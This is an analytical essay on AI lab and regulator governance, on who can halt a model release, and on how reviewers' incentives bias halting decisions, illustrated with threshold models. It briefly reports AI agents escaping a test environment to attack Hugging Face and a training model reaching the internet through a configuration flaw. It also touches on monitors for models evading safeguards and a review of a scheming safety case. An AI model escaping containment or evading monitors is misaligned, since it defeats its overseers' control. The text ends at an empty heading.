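# Do incentives inside AI labs and oversight bodies favour continuing deployment over halting it?

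## Who decides whether an AI model is released, restricted or halted

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each developer first judges for itself whether a new model is safe enough to use and sell. That judgement usually passes through an internal review body, which is a committee, officer or team that assesses a model's risks and either advises on its release or decides it. Executives and boards of directors rank above these bodies. Oversight bodies are the government offices, regulators and independent auditors that examine AI developers from outside.

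The people in all these posts have salaries, careers and colleagues, and many own shares. Industry observers disagree about whether those interests, along with appointment rules and the procedures that apply when nobody objects, push reviewers towards letting a model go ahead. The answer depends a good deal on who holds which powers, including the power to take a decision away from someone else.

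### What counts as a halt

A halt is any decision that stops or holds back a model, including pausing training, refusing or delaying a release, restricting access, and withdrawing a model that customers already use. Some halts are much more disruptive than others. In a rollback, the developer replaces a new version with an earlier one, so customers still have a working product. OpenAI did this in April 2025 after an update to its GPT-4o model produced responses that flattered users. Stopping a training run is more disruptive because it delays every product the company meant to build on the result.

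OpenAI halted work in several ways in the second half of 2026. In July its AI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, and it stopped many smaller research jobs until engineers had moved them to more secure systems. On 20 September a model in training used a configuration flaw to reach the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The company also held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026)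 gives as an example of taking more time to meet safety standards. OpenAI presented each of these halts as a delay rather than a decision to abandon a model.

### Why internal use is deployment

Deployment means the use of a model, either externally by customers or internally by the developer's staff and in its research. "Release" usually refers only to external use, which leaves out a good part of the risk. OpenAI divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. In the research stage, the model runs in a sandbox, a sealed computing environment with restricted privileges. Once the model is deployed internally, employees can give it access to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure, according to IT之家. At that stage, a model can leak data or evade its controls before any customer has seen it.

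The distinction also affects how much a company loses by halting a model. In a partial halt, where the company refuses to sell the model but lets its researchers go on using it, the company gives up revenue for a time but keeps much of the technical benefit. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with Californian and European AI law, allows continued development and internal use, like release, only if the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable. However, its detailed procedures apply to internally deployed models only in some cases, chiefly where a model might circumvent the people and systems overseeing it.

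### Frontier safety frameworks

Most large developers have published a frontier safety framework, a policy on which model capabilities require which safeguards and when the company will halt. In 2023, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* already described companies setting risk thresholds in advance, committing to safeguards at each one, and being ready to pause development or deployment if those safeguards were missing. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a later comparison of the published policies by the evaluation group METR, lists among their shared features a commitment to stop developing a model if dangerous capabilities appear before the safeguards are in place.

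OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars deployment of a model that reaches the "High" level in a dangerous capability until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the associated risks. It also requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches "Critical", whether or not the company plans to deploy it. The separate governance framework's definition of the harms at issue includes a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

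These rules leave a lot to judgement. Test results inform the decision on whether a model has crossed a threshold, but OpenAI describes that decision as "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". This judgement can be cautious. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out, although it had no direct evidence that they had. But people who work for the company that wrote the rules decide what "sufficiently" and "acceptable" mean. The company can also change the rules without any outsider's agreement. At OpenAI, the legal department runs the process for amending the governance framework, and material changes go to board members for oversight, with a public explanation within 30 days.

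### OpenAI

An OpenAI model must pass a safety review to move from one stage to the next. Staff first test its capabilities and safeguards. Accounts differ on who these staff are. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had in July disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) records OpenAI's reply that the team still exists.

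The findings may then go to the Safety Advisory Group. Its members are OpenAI leaders from several parts of the company, so they belong to the management they advise. The group recommends what safeguards a deployment needs, but OpenAI states that its leadership "can approve or reject these recommendations". Executives can therefore go ahead against the group's advice, or halt when the group has not asked for it. In its November 2026 account, OpenAI wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the group, which does not commit it to reviewing every one.

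The Safety and Security Committee sits above the executives. It is a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the business. When OpenAI (2024) announced the committee, it could only make recommendations to the full board, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, was one of its four founding members. By September 2024 Altman had left the committee, and OpenAI had announced that the committee, together with the full board, could delay a release until safety concerns were dealt with. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* says the committee and the board reviewed the safety assessment of a model called o1 and will receive regular reports on later models.

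Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning, now chairs the committee. Its newest member, Paul Christiano, is an AI safety researcher who has worked at the US government's AI testing office. He is also a non-voting observer on the board of OpenAI Group, the commercial company. The OpenAI Foundation gives the committee governance over safety and security across all of OpenAI, including OpenAI Group. The committee therefore has authority over releases, but the executives' decision stands unless it steps in.

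Some decisions to halt are made below this level. OpenAI has automated systems that monitor models for attempts to gain unauthorised access, steal data or get round safeguards. Help Net Security reports that when there is a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the teams on duty are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. For all of OpenAI's stronger models, the rule covers reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools. IT之家 reports that a control system built into the computing infrastructure can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of the order.

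Here, those who want to continue must produce the evidence. OpenAI has proposed extending that principle to whole training runs. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, it argues that continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run should require structured safety documentation. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a structured written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so in September they were more a goal than a working requirement. By November, it listed them among the processes it had introduced.

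### Anthropic

A Responsible Scaling Officer is in charge of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the October 2024 version, this officer and the chief executive together decided whether a model had adequate safeguards and could go ahead. They had to share their decision with the board and a separate trust before proceeding, but did not need the consent of either. Anthropic has revised the policy several times since. The officer was also a management insider. Jared Kaplan took over the post from Sam McCandlish in October 2024, and both men are co-founders of the company.

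Anthropic's board can overrule the chief executive, as boards generally can. It has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October 2026 were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to a Reuters report in The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Who decides at Anthropic therefore depends on who picks the board, which the company explained in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, made public in October 2026. The prospectus sets out five classes of share, which Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describe as follows.

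| Class | Holder | Voting rights | Share in profits and assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, among others | One vote per share; together 49.9% on general shareholder matters | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, a company of seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% on general shareholder matters, including the election of directors whom the Trust does not choose | None |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the board; generally no other votes | None |
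| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited matters only | None |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes, as non-voting stock |

The founders' 50.1% stays fixed however many Class A shares the company sells. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that each continuing founder has one vote on how to use it and a majority decides, so any four of the seven control the outcome. Kaplan and McCandlish are among the seven. The arrangement ends about three years after the number of founders at the company falls below three, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*. The Class F share pays nothing, but each founder also has an interest in more than 240 million Class A shares, counting options and similar awards.

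Anthropic presents its Long-Term Benefit Trust as a check on commercial pressure. The Trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company and expertise in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. The Trust's power over a model is indirect. NDTV Profit notes that it cannot dismiss the chief executive under the powers in the prospectus. To stop a release that the chief executive wanted, the trustees would have to persuade the directors they had chosen, or replace them, and the board would then have to give the order. That could work in a dispute that lasted months, but it seems unlikely to work for a release planned for the following week.

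Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees can overrule the Trust if they act together. The employees would vote through Class E shares, which carry votes on special matters and which they receive almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. When Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, it already said that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. On Mowshowitz's reading, the Trust has some protection because the founders cannot overrule it alone, but its majority on the board holds only as long as founders and staff do not unite against it. He also judges that the Trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

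Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, so its directors must weigh its stated public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects alongside those of shareholders. The law therefore allows the board to halt a model at a loss, but does not require it to do so in any given case. The company warns investors that it may delay or abandon opportunities because of this duty. However, stock-exchange rules exempt Anthropic from having a fully independent committee to nominate directors. The Standard reports that Anthropic has used the exemption to give a seat on that committee to Daniela Amodei, who is its president, a co-founder and the chief executive's sister.

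### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind belongs to Google, and its review bodies are committees of Google staff. The 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework set "critical capability levels", points at which a model could do severe harm without added safeguards. Under the February 2025 version, a model that reached one could go on general release only after a corporate governance body found its safety case adequate. One body named for such reviews was the company's AGI Safety Council, led by DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. On paper, this gave the council a power to decide that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group lacks. The council still answers to Google's management, which answers to the board of the parent company, Alphabet, where Larry Page and Sergey Brin have long held a majority of the shareholder votes.

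Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, the company would not release a model it rated "high" risk until it had reduced the risk, and it would stop developing one it rated "critical". Reviewers from several disciplines assessed the remaining risk and advised a leadership team, which decided whether to approve the model or ask for more tests or safeguards. Mark Zuckerberg is both chief executive and controlling shareholder, so no board can overrule him for long. Neither company has an equivalent of Anthropic's Trust.

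### The bodies outside

Oversight comes mainly from three public bodies and from independent auditors. The UK AI Security Institute, a British government body, tests frontier models, largely by agreement with their developers. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation does similar work within the Department of Commerce. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has legal powers that the other two lack because it enforces the EU's AI Act against the makers of general-purpose models. Independent auditors are private organisations that check whether a developer is following its own framework or the law, and the developer often pays them.

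## How a reviewer's incentives differ from ordinary management pressure

An auditor who depends on a developer for fees has a reason to be lenient even if nobody at the company asks for a favourable report. So does an employee on an internal review body who owns shares in the company. A reviewer whose manager demands approval by Friday may approve the same model, but that pressure comes from the manager, whom the company can replace. Replacing the auditor or the employee would do much less, because whoever took over the post would have the same incentive.

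### Pressure from a manager and incentives built into a post

Management pressure is what a superior does to get a particular result, such as giving an order, setting a deadline or a tight budget, or hinting that the answer should be yes. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) draws on more than a dozen case studies of companies trying to improve how they worked. Managers at these companies told people to work faster, raised targets and punished those who missed them. They also used subtler methods, such as reviewing performance more often or sending more senior people to do it. At one company, senior vice-presidents reviewed the performance of individual machines on the factory floor. Elsewhere, a project manager whose part of the product had fallen behind had to call his boss every hour until the prototype met its specifications.

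A structural incentive comes from the pay, shares, career prospects and appointment rules that determine what a reviewer gains or loses by each decision. It works without anyone giving an order, and it persists when the manager changes because the new one inherits the same pay scheme and reporting lines. Over time, it also affects who does the job. A company that finds strict reviewers tiresome can hire lenient ones, and the strict ones may choose to leave. After a few years, the team can become more lenient without any member changing their mind.

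This sorting makes the effect of a position hard to measure. Most studies of partiality among expert witnesses use records of real cases, and *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* points out that these records cannot show why the experts were partial. Working for one side may have influenced them, or the lawyers may have picked experts who already favoured their side.

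Outside reviewers of AI models have structural incentives too. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an independent review of Google DeepMind's argument that a model was incapable of scheming (covertly pursuing its own aims). The reviewers found important gaps, which they attributed to the state of the field rather than to Google DeepMind in particular. They wrote that they had taken care to be constructive because published criticism might discourage developers from sharing safety cases in future. That precaution seems sensible, but the same concern gives a reviewer who wants continued access a reason to be gentle, whether or not the developer asks for it.

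Pressure and structure often overlap. Repenning and Sterman found that when managers asked people to work harder for a while, the extra effort often became standard procedure. Similarly, a tight deadline for one AI release is pressure, but if every release has one and promotions go to the people who meet it, the deadline has become part of the structure.

Organisational structure can also shield reviewers from pressure. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), other high-risk industries separate the people who assess risks from those who make decisions, which helps prevent commercial pressure from overriding safety. The evaluation found few such arrangements in the frameworks of twelve AI providers. Seven scored 0% on internal audit, and the highest score was Microsoft's 50%. OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver scored 90% on whether they have a board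 risk committee explicitly responsible for AI safety, but no other provider scored above 25%.

### Halting thresholds for society and for the reviewer

A simple model helps to show when a reviewer's incentives are biased and by how much. Let p be the probability that an AI model will do serious harm if the developer releases it, and H the size of that harm. Let B be the benefit that society loses by a wrongful halt, which means stopping a model that would have done no serious harm. On average, a release costs society pH and a halt costs it (1 − p)B. Society should therefore halt when

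pH > (1 − p)B, which is the same as p > B / (B + H).

The right-hand side of the second formula is society's halting threshold, the probability of serious harm above which a halt is worthwhile. It falls as the possible harm grows relative to the benefit. The threshold also depends on the kind of halt. A two-week delay usually loses much less benefit than a cancellation, so a delay is worthwhile at a lower probability of harm if the developer can use the time to make the model safer.

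The reviewer faces different costs. Any halt costs the reviewer h, which might consist of angry colleagues, a lower share price or a reputation for being difficult. A wrongful release costs the reviewer r, perhaps through dismissal or disgrace, but only if someone traces the decision back to that person, which happens with probability a. A reviewer who considers only these personal costs halts when

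p·a·r > h, which is the same as p > h / (a·r).

The reviewer's decision no longer depends on H or B. Such a reviewer would treat a model that might kill thousands of people exactly like one that might crash a website, as long as the personal consequences for the reviewer were the same.

The numbers in the following two cases are invented.

| | B | H | Society's threshold | h | a | r | Reviewer's threshold |
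|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: employee reviewing a powerful general-purpose model | 10 | 1000 | 10/1010, about 1% | 1 | 0.3 | 10 | 1/3, about 33% |
| Case 2: official reviewing a useful model of moderate risk | 10 | 40 | 10/50, or 20% | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 0.1/10, or 1% |

Suppose the model in the first case has a 10% chance of doing serious harm. Society loses 100 on average if the model is released and 9 if it is halted, so it should be halted. But the employee expects to lose only 0.3 by approving it and is certain to lose 1 by stopping it, and so approves it. In the second case, suppose the chance of serious harm is 5%. Society now loses 2 on average if the model is released and 9.5 if it is halted, so it should be released. But the official expects to lose 0.5 by approving it and only 0.1 by halting it, and so halts it.

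The same model therefore produces a bias in either direction. The employee is too permissive because a halt harms them immediately while blame for a disaster is uncertain, whereas the official is too cautious because blame is certain and a halt does them almost no harm. *Career Concerns, Inaction and Market Inefficiency* (Borenstein, Busse and Kellogg, 2012) studies this kind of caution in utility regulation, where people worried about their careers may avoid an action that is worthwhile on average because it could be associated with a bad outcome. Approving a new product can be the risky action for an official, while halting may be the risky one for an employee whose colleagues have worked on a launch for a year.

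The case an AI reviewer resembles depends on the sizes of h, a and r, which differ between posts. Members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, for example, only advise. They may escape blame if executives overrule a warning, but they also have less to fear from giving one.

### Why a justified halt earns so little credit

Even when a halt was right, h usually remains, because a halted model seldom shows what it would have done. Colleagues therefore rarely know that the reviewer saved them from a disaster, and have little reason to be grateful. Repenning and Sterman's "Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened" describes the same problem with preventing breakdowns in factories.

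In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes what statisticians call the "selective labels problem", which arises when the data for judging a set of decisions come from the system that made them. For instance, a judge who keeps a defendant in jail before trial cannot observe whether that person would have committed a crime if released. Similarly, a developer can count the harmful models it released but not the harmful ones it stopped.

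As a rough illustration, if the employee in the model's first case incurred h only for wrongful halts, the threshold would fall from 33% to 25%, still far above society's 1%. Adding a reward of 10 for every justified halt would lower it to about 7%. In this example, the missing credit for justified halts raises the threshold more than the undeserved blame for them.

An overcautious official benefits because nobody can easily prove that a model they blocked was harmless. Whether the lack of evidence favours release or caution depends on who notices a halt straight away. Inside a company, colleagues know the same day that a launch is off, but the people who would have benefited from a model that an official blocks may never hear of it.

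Sometimes the evidence does exist. When OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September 2026, it had already seen one of them reach the internet. A halt is much easier to defend after an incident like that than when it is based on a forecast. In the model, h is lower after an incident, so a reviewer who halts then might still not halt when an equally serious incident is only predicted.

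### What happens if the reviewer cares about the public

So far, the reviewer has been entirely selfish, which is unfair to most people who go into safety work. Let w be the weight that the reviewer gives to society's losses compared with personal ones. The reviewer now halts when

p·a·r + w·p·H > h + w·(1 − p)·B,

and the threshold becomes (h + wB) / (a·r + w(B + H)). It always lies between the selfish threshold and society's.

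| Weight on society's losses (w) | Threshold in case 1 | Threshold in case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 1% |
| 0.01 | 8.4% | 1.9% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 7.3% |
| 1 | 1.1% | 16.8% |
| Society's own threshold | 1% | 20% |

Concern for the public moves the employee's threshold towards society's much faster than it moves the official's, because in the employee's case the harm to society is so large compared with anything that could happen to the reviewer. The employee needs to give the public a weight of only 0.003 to get halfway to society's threshold, whereas the official needs a weight of 0.2. This is a good reason not to assume that a reviewer with shares will approve a catastrophic model. Even someone who cares mostly about money might stop a model they believed had a 10% chance of killing a large number of people.

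A regulator's public spirit may not be enough to ensure good decisions when the regulated company controls which mistakes become known. *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (Leaver, 2007) models a regulator who wants to make good decisions but also to look competent to colleagues and future employers. The regulator must be either tough or generous towards a utility company, and the right choice depends on the company's costs. Only the company knows these costs for certain, while the regulator receives an imperfect signal that is more accurate for abler regulators.

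The company threatens to complain publicly, or "squawk", if the regulator is tough by mistake, and stays silent if the regulator is generous by mistake. Weaker regulators know that they make more mistakes, so they have a reason to be generous, which keeps those mistakes hidden. But if they were always generous, observers would treat every tough decision as a sign of ability, and weaker regulators would then want to be tough as well. In equilibrium, able regulators follow their signals, while weaker ones are sometimes generous regardless of theirs. The more regulators care about reputation relative to public service, the more often they are too generous.

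An AI developer also tends to know more about its model than outsiders do, and it can complain loudly about a delay. However, the parallel is weaker for catastrophes, which a company could hardly hide. Leaver's mechanism seems more relevant to smaller harms that only the developer can notice.

### Moral seduction

The calculations above assume that reviewers estimate p honestly and accurately, but their interests may influence the estimate. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) call this process "moral seduction" in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*. Writing after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, they argued that most professionals with a conflict of interest do not knowingly decide to be corrupt, but that pressures gradually slant their conclusions while they go on believing that their work is sound.

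The theory holds that auditors' working arrangements affect how they treat evidence. Managers hire and fire the auditors who check their accounts, auditors often go on to work for their clients, and audit firms sell those clients other services. People with a stake in a conclusion tend to look for evidence that supports it and examine contrary evidence more harshly. They are also more willing to accept someone else's biased proposal than to make one themselves. An auditor who only has to approve or reject a client's accounts is therefore at risk of accepting biased ones, and so is a reviewer who receives a safety case that the developer has already written.

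Moore and colleagues suggest that seduction proceeds one step at a time. In the first year, an auditor accepts an accounting practice that the rules barely permit. The next year, the client slightly breaks the rules, and objecting would call the earlier approval into question. In the third year, the auditor endorses a clear violation to avoid admitting past errors, hoping that the client will fix it. By the fourth year, the auditor and the client are both covering up the violation. At each point, objecting has immediate and certain consequences for the auditor, while the penalty for going along is distant and may never come. An AI reviewer who accepts a thin set of tests for one model could find it similarly hard to object when the developer presents similar tests for a more capable successor.

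In the threshold model, this bias changes the reviewer's estimate of p. Stronger penalties may not offset it, because they work best on people who know that they are taking a risk. For example, the employee in the first case who puts a weight of 0.1 on society's losses has a threshold of 1.9%. If the true probability of serious harm is 4%, the employee should halt. But if months of working with the product team have lowered the employee's estimate to 1%, the employee will approve the model, believing that the risk is acceptable. A penalty ten times as large would lower the threshold only to about 1.5%, which is still above the employee's estimate, so the decision would stay the same.

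*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested whether people can put such a bias aside when it pays to do so. The experimenters divided 112 volunteers into groups of four: a buyer and a seller of a company, each with an agent. After advising their side, the agents gave the experimenters a private valuation. The experimenters asked them to be impartial and paid them a bonus for coming close to the $14 million valuation set by a panel of professors. The sellers' agents still valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuations by only about $0.13 million.

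Agents on a fixed fee were biased too, and the type of payment had no significant effect on private valuations. With only 56 agents spread over six conditions, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that taking away an employee's shares would be enough to make them impartial about the company's model.

If the bias is unconscious, changing the job makes more sense than lecturing the person doing it. In testimony to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, published as *The Challenge of Auditor Independence*, Bazerman dismissed better training and stronger sanctions and called for removing the conflicts themselves. The 2006 article proposed fixed-term contracts during which the client could not dismiss the auditor, a ban on auditors taking jobs with the companies they audit, and independent assessments instead of simple approval. Brundage,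 Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, recommend similar protections for auditors of AI developers, including cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between companies and auditors, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and an urgent search for other ways to pay for audits.

In *Ameliorating conflicts of interest in auditing*, Nelson (2006) replied that the argument gave too little weight to recent reforms, which had changed the incentives of both auditors and the companies they audit, and that more research was needed. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006) answered in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* that doing nothing was riskier than reform. Nelson had a point about the evidence, because the original article described only indirect evidence on whether the power to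 hire and fire auditors lowers audit quality, and mixed results from studies of compulsory rotation between audit firms.

### How to tell structure from pressure

A search for incriminating messages won't settle whether a reviewer is biased. In hearings in 2000, SEC commissioners looked for an email or memo that would prove deliberate bias, and accounting lobbyists replied that there was no evidence of a single tainted audit. Moore and colleagues answer that unconscious bias leaves no such memo, because there is no corrupt intention to record. Daniel Murrie, a forensic psychologist, told Pacific Standard for *Bias in the Court* that "nobody thinks they're the hired gun". The claim about unconscious bias may well be true, but no inquiry can rule out a bias that leaves no trace, so the claim needs a test that could prove it wrong.

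Real cases usually mix structural incentives with management pressure. Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, had an internal group whose job was to hold its auditors to high standards. The group made recommendations on the Enron account, and the firm's leaders, who had a structural interest in keeping the client, openly overruled them.

The most informative test is to keep the people the same, change the structure they work in, and see whether their decisions change without anyone telling them what to conclude. Experimenters can approximate this by randomly assigning similar people to different roles. In the first experiment of their 2010 paper, Moore and colleagues gave 139 professional auditors from a large US firm five difficult accounting problems. Half of the auditors imagined that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. The first group approved the company's accounting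 29% of the time and the second 21%. This modest difference came from one line of instructions about an imaginary employer. Both groups rejected most of the accounts, so the incentive influenced their judgements but didn't determine them.

In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie and his colleagues report a stronger result with experts who believed that the work was real. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders' files, and misled some into thinking that they were working for the prosecution and others that they were working for the defence. Those who thought they worked for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they worked for the defence. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations, which is large by the usual conventions in psychology. The experts were assigned to sides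 at random, so the difference can't be explained by each side choosing sympathetic experts.

Later results are less consistent. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, asked 159 psychologists and psychology students to assess a child's testimony on behalf of the defence, the victim's side or the court. Credibility ratings did not differ significantly between the roles, but those working for the defence emphasised evidence against the testimony more than those on the victim's side did. A structured method of comparing hypotheses, which intelligence analysts use to avoid bias, made no significant difference. This is a reason to be sceptical of checklists as a remedy, although the participants were not experts working on a real case.

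Some studies look at changes in how real jobs are structured, such as who pays pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat or when a bank rotates its loan officers. Leaver compared US state electricity commissions whose regulators serve terms of different lengths. If companies buy off regulators, longer terms should give companies more opportunity to do so and lead to fewer reviews of electricity prices when costs are falling. If regulators are mainly protecting their reputations, longer terms should make them less anxious and lead to more reviews. The data fitted the second prediction. Moving from a five-year to a six-year term raised the probability of a review in a given year by about 6 percentage points on average, and the extra year in the term saved a typical household around $20 a year. States did not choose term lengths at random, though, so Leaver had to correct for this statistically.

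The AI developers' own history contains no comparably clean test. Anthropic's change of Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024 coincided with a new version of its policy, and Altman left OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee around the time the committee's powers grew. In both cases, the change of people or the change of rules could explain any difference in later decisions. A developer could run a better test by paying half of its reviewers, chosen at random, in cash instead of shares and comparing how the two halves rate the same models.

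## The case that the structures favour continuing

Without such a test, people who believe that the structures favour continuing rely on reasoning about incentives and on what insiders have seen. They argue that a release brings money and prestige within weeks, much of it to people whose names are on the product, while any serious harm is uncertain, may take years to appear, and mostly falls on people outside the company. The reviewers work for the company that gains, and a company that waits loses customers to rivals. If this is right, developers will make more wrongful releases and fewer wrongful halts than impartial reviewers would, even if everyone involved is sincere.

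The view has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, reviewers approve models that they believe are unsafe. In the weak version, they approve only models that they believe are safe, but their position has influenced that belief, much as Moore and colleagues described in auditors. If the strong version is true, a leaked message or a former employee could reveal that some reviewers privately disagreed with their own approvals. If only the weak version is true, reviewers have no hidden doubts to reveal, and the bias would show up only in a comparison with reviewers who had no stake in the release. None of the best-known critics makes the strong claim about reviewers, and those who come closest are talking about executives.

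### Early gains and distant harms

In early September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), they were trying to convince Wall Street that their businesses were growing fast while assuring governments that their models did not pose unacceptable risks. OpenAI said it would soon release its Astra model broadly, although the model had reached the "critical" threshold in cybersecurity. It said it would at first limit the model's most powerful cyber capabilities to trusted testers. Anthropic updated its models in response to criticism that they cost too much and that one of them refused requests too readily. Customers can complain as soon as they find a model too cautious, but the people a reckless model might harm usually can't object in advance because they don't yet know who they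 are.

Brundage and colleagues make a related point about outsiders, who receive both the benefits and the risks of AI systems but have little ability to scrutinise or contest the results. The threshold model can show how much this matters for a company as a whole. With p, B and H as before, suppose the company keeps a share b of the benefit and bears a share c of the harm, for example through lawsuits. Any halt also costs it D, the business that goes to rivals in the meantime. Society can ignore D if the rivals gain what the company loses. A company that considers only its own interests halts when

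p·c·H > (1 − p)·b·B + D, which is the same as p > (bB + D) / (bB + cH).

The following thresholds use the invented figures for a powerful model from the earlier example, B = 10 and H = 1000.

| Company's position | b | c | D | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps all the benefit and bears all the harm | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1% |
| Keeps half the benefit and bears a twentieth of the harm | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0 | 9% |
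| The same, but loses business to rivals | 0.5 | 0.05 | 5 | 18% |

In this example, a company without rivals would still accept about nine times as much risk as society should, and competition doubles its threshold. If all developers agreed to slow down, D would disappear and the threshold would return to 9%. Closing the rest of the gap would take another measure, such as legal liability for damage or an outside body with the power to halt a release. The shares are guesses, and the gap would shrink if executives cared about the public or expected a disaster to destroy the company.

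### Reviewers who work for the company they review

Many AI developers have teams whose job is to look after the public interest. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, argues that these teams will be largely ineffective unless they are independent. A company can try to protect them by giving the final say to directors with a duty to the public, but critics expect those directors to yield to pressure too. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) summarises the "standard critique" of such guardians, which is that they have no incentive to pursue the mission and face constant pressure from founders, investors and employees who own shares. The article itself also warns that guardians with too much freedom could damage the company and its mission.

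Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two former members of the OpenAI nonprofit's board, came to agree with the critics. The board's mandate was to uphold the nonprofit's mission of benefiting humanity. In *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board*, published in The Economist, Toner and McCauley (2024) concluded that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". They thought that if any company could have governed itself successfully, it would have been OpenAI, and they called on governments to regulate.

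This claim about how profit affects an institution belongs with the weak version, because it can be true without anyone acting in bad faith. The evidence behind it is less direct than it seems. Both women were directors when the board voted in November 2023 to remove Sam Altman, who soon returned as chief executive. They write as parties to that dispute, and the board's stated reason was that Altman had not been consistently candid. The episode shows how hard it was for directors to remove a popular chief executive, but not whether they could have stopped a particular model, which might have been easier.

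Jan Leike led OpenAI's work on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act as people intend, until he resigned in May 2024. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). Leike was criticising the priorities of OpenAI's leaders, with whom he had been disagreeing, so his complaint is about management pressure at least as much as structure. It also fits the weak claim. If safety work comes second to products, reviewers may have too little time or evidence to find a danger, and can then approve a model believing it to be safe.

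In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that the companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", and that specially designed governance structures are not enough to change this. According to the letter, the companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems and the quality of their safeguards, but have only weak obligations to share this information with governments, and confidentiality agreements stop employees from disclosing it themselves. The signatories added that whistleblower laws offer too little protection because they focus on illegal activity, while many AI risks are not yet regulated. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and to give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns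 with the board, regulators and an independent organisation.

The letter accuses companies of keeping outsiders from judging their models, not reviewers of approving models they think unsafe. But it suggests why such approvals would be hard to confirm even if they happened, since an employee who witnessed one might be afraid to report it. TIME counted eleven current or former OpenAI employees among the signatories, and all four who still worked there withheld their names.

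Outside auditors provide only a limited check while the developer controls what they see. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information. They divide audits into four levels of assurance. Current practice reaches the first level at best, where auditors still depend heavily on what the company tells them. Auditors could rule out serious deception only at the fourth level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. On this view, the public is right to distrust companies that are "checking their own homework", whether the company is lying or has merely convinced itself, so the argument does not depend on showing that companies lie. Several co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and so have an interest in outside review.

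### Rivals that gain from a delay

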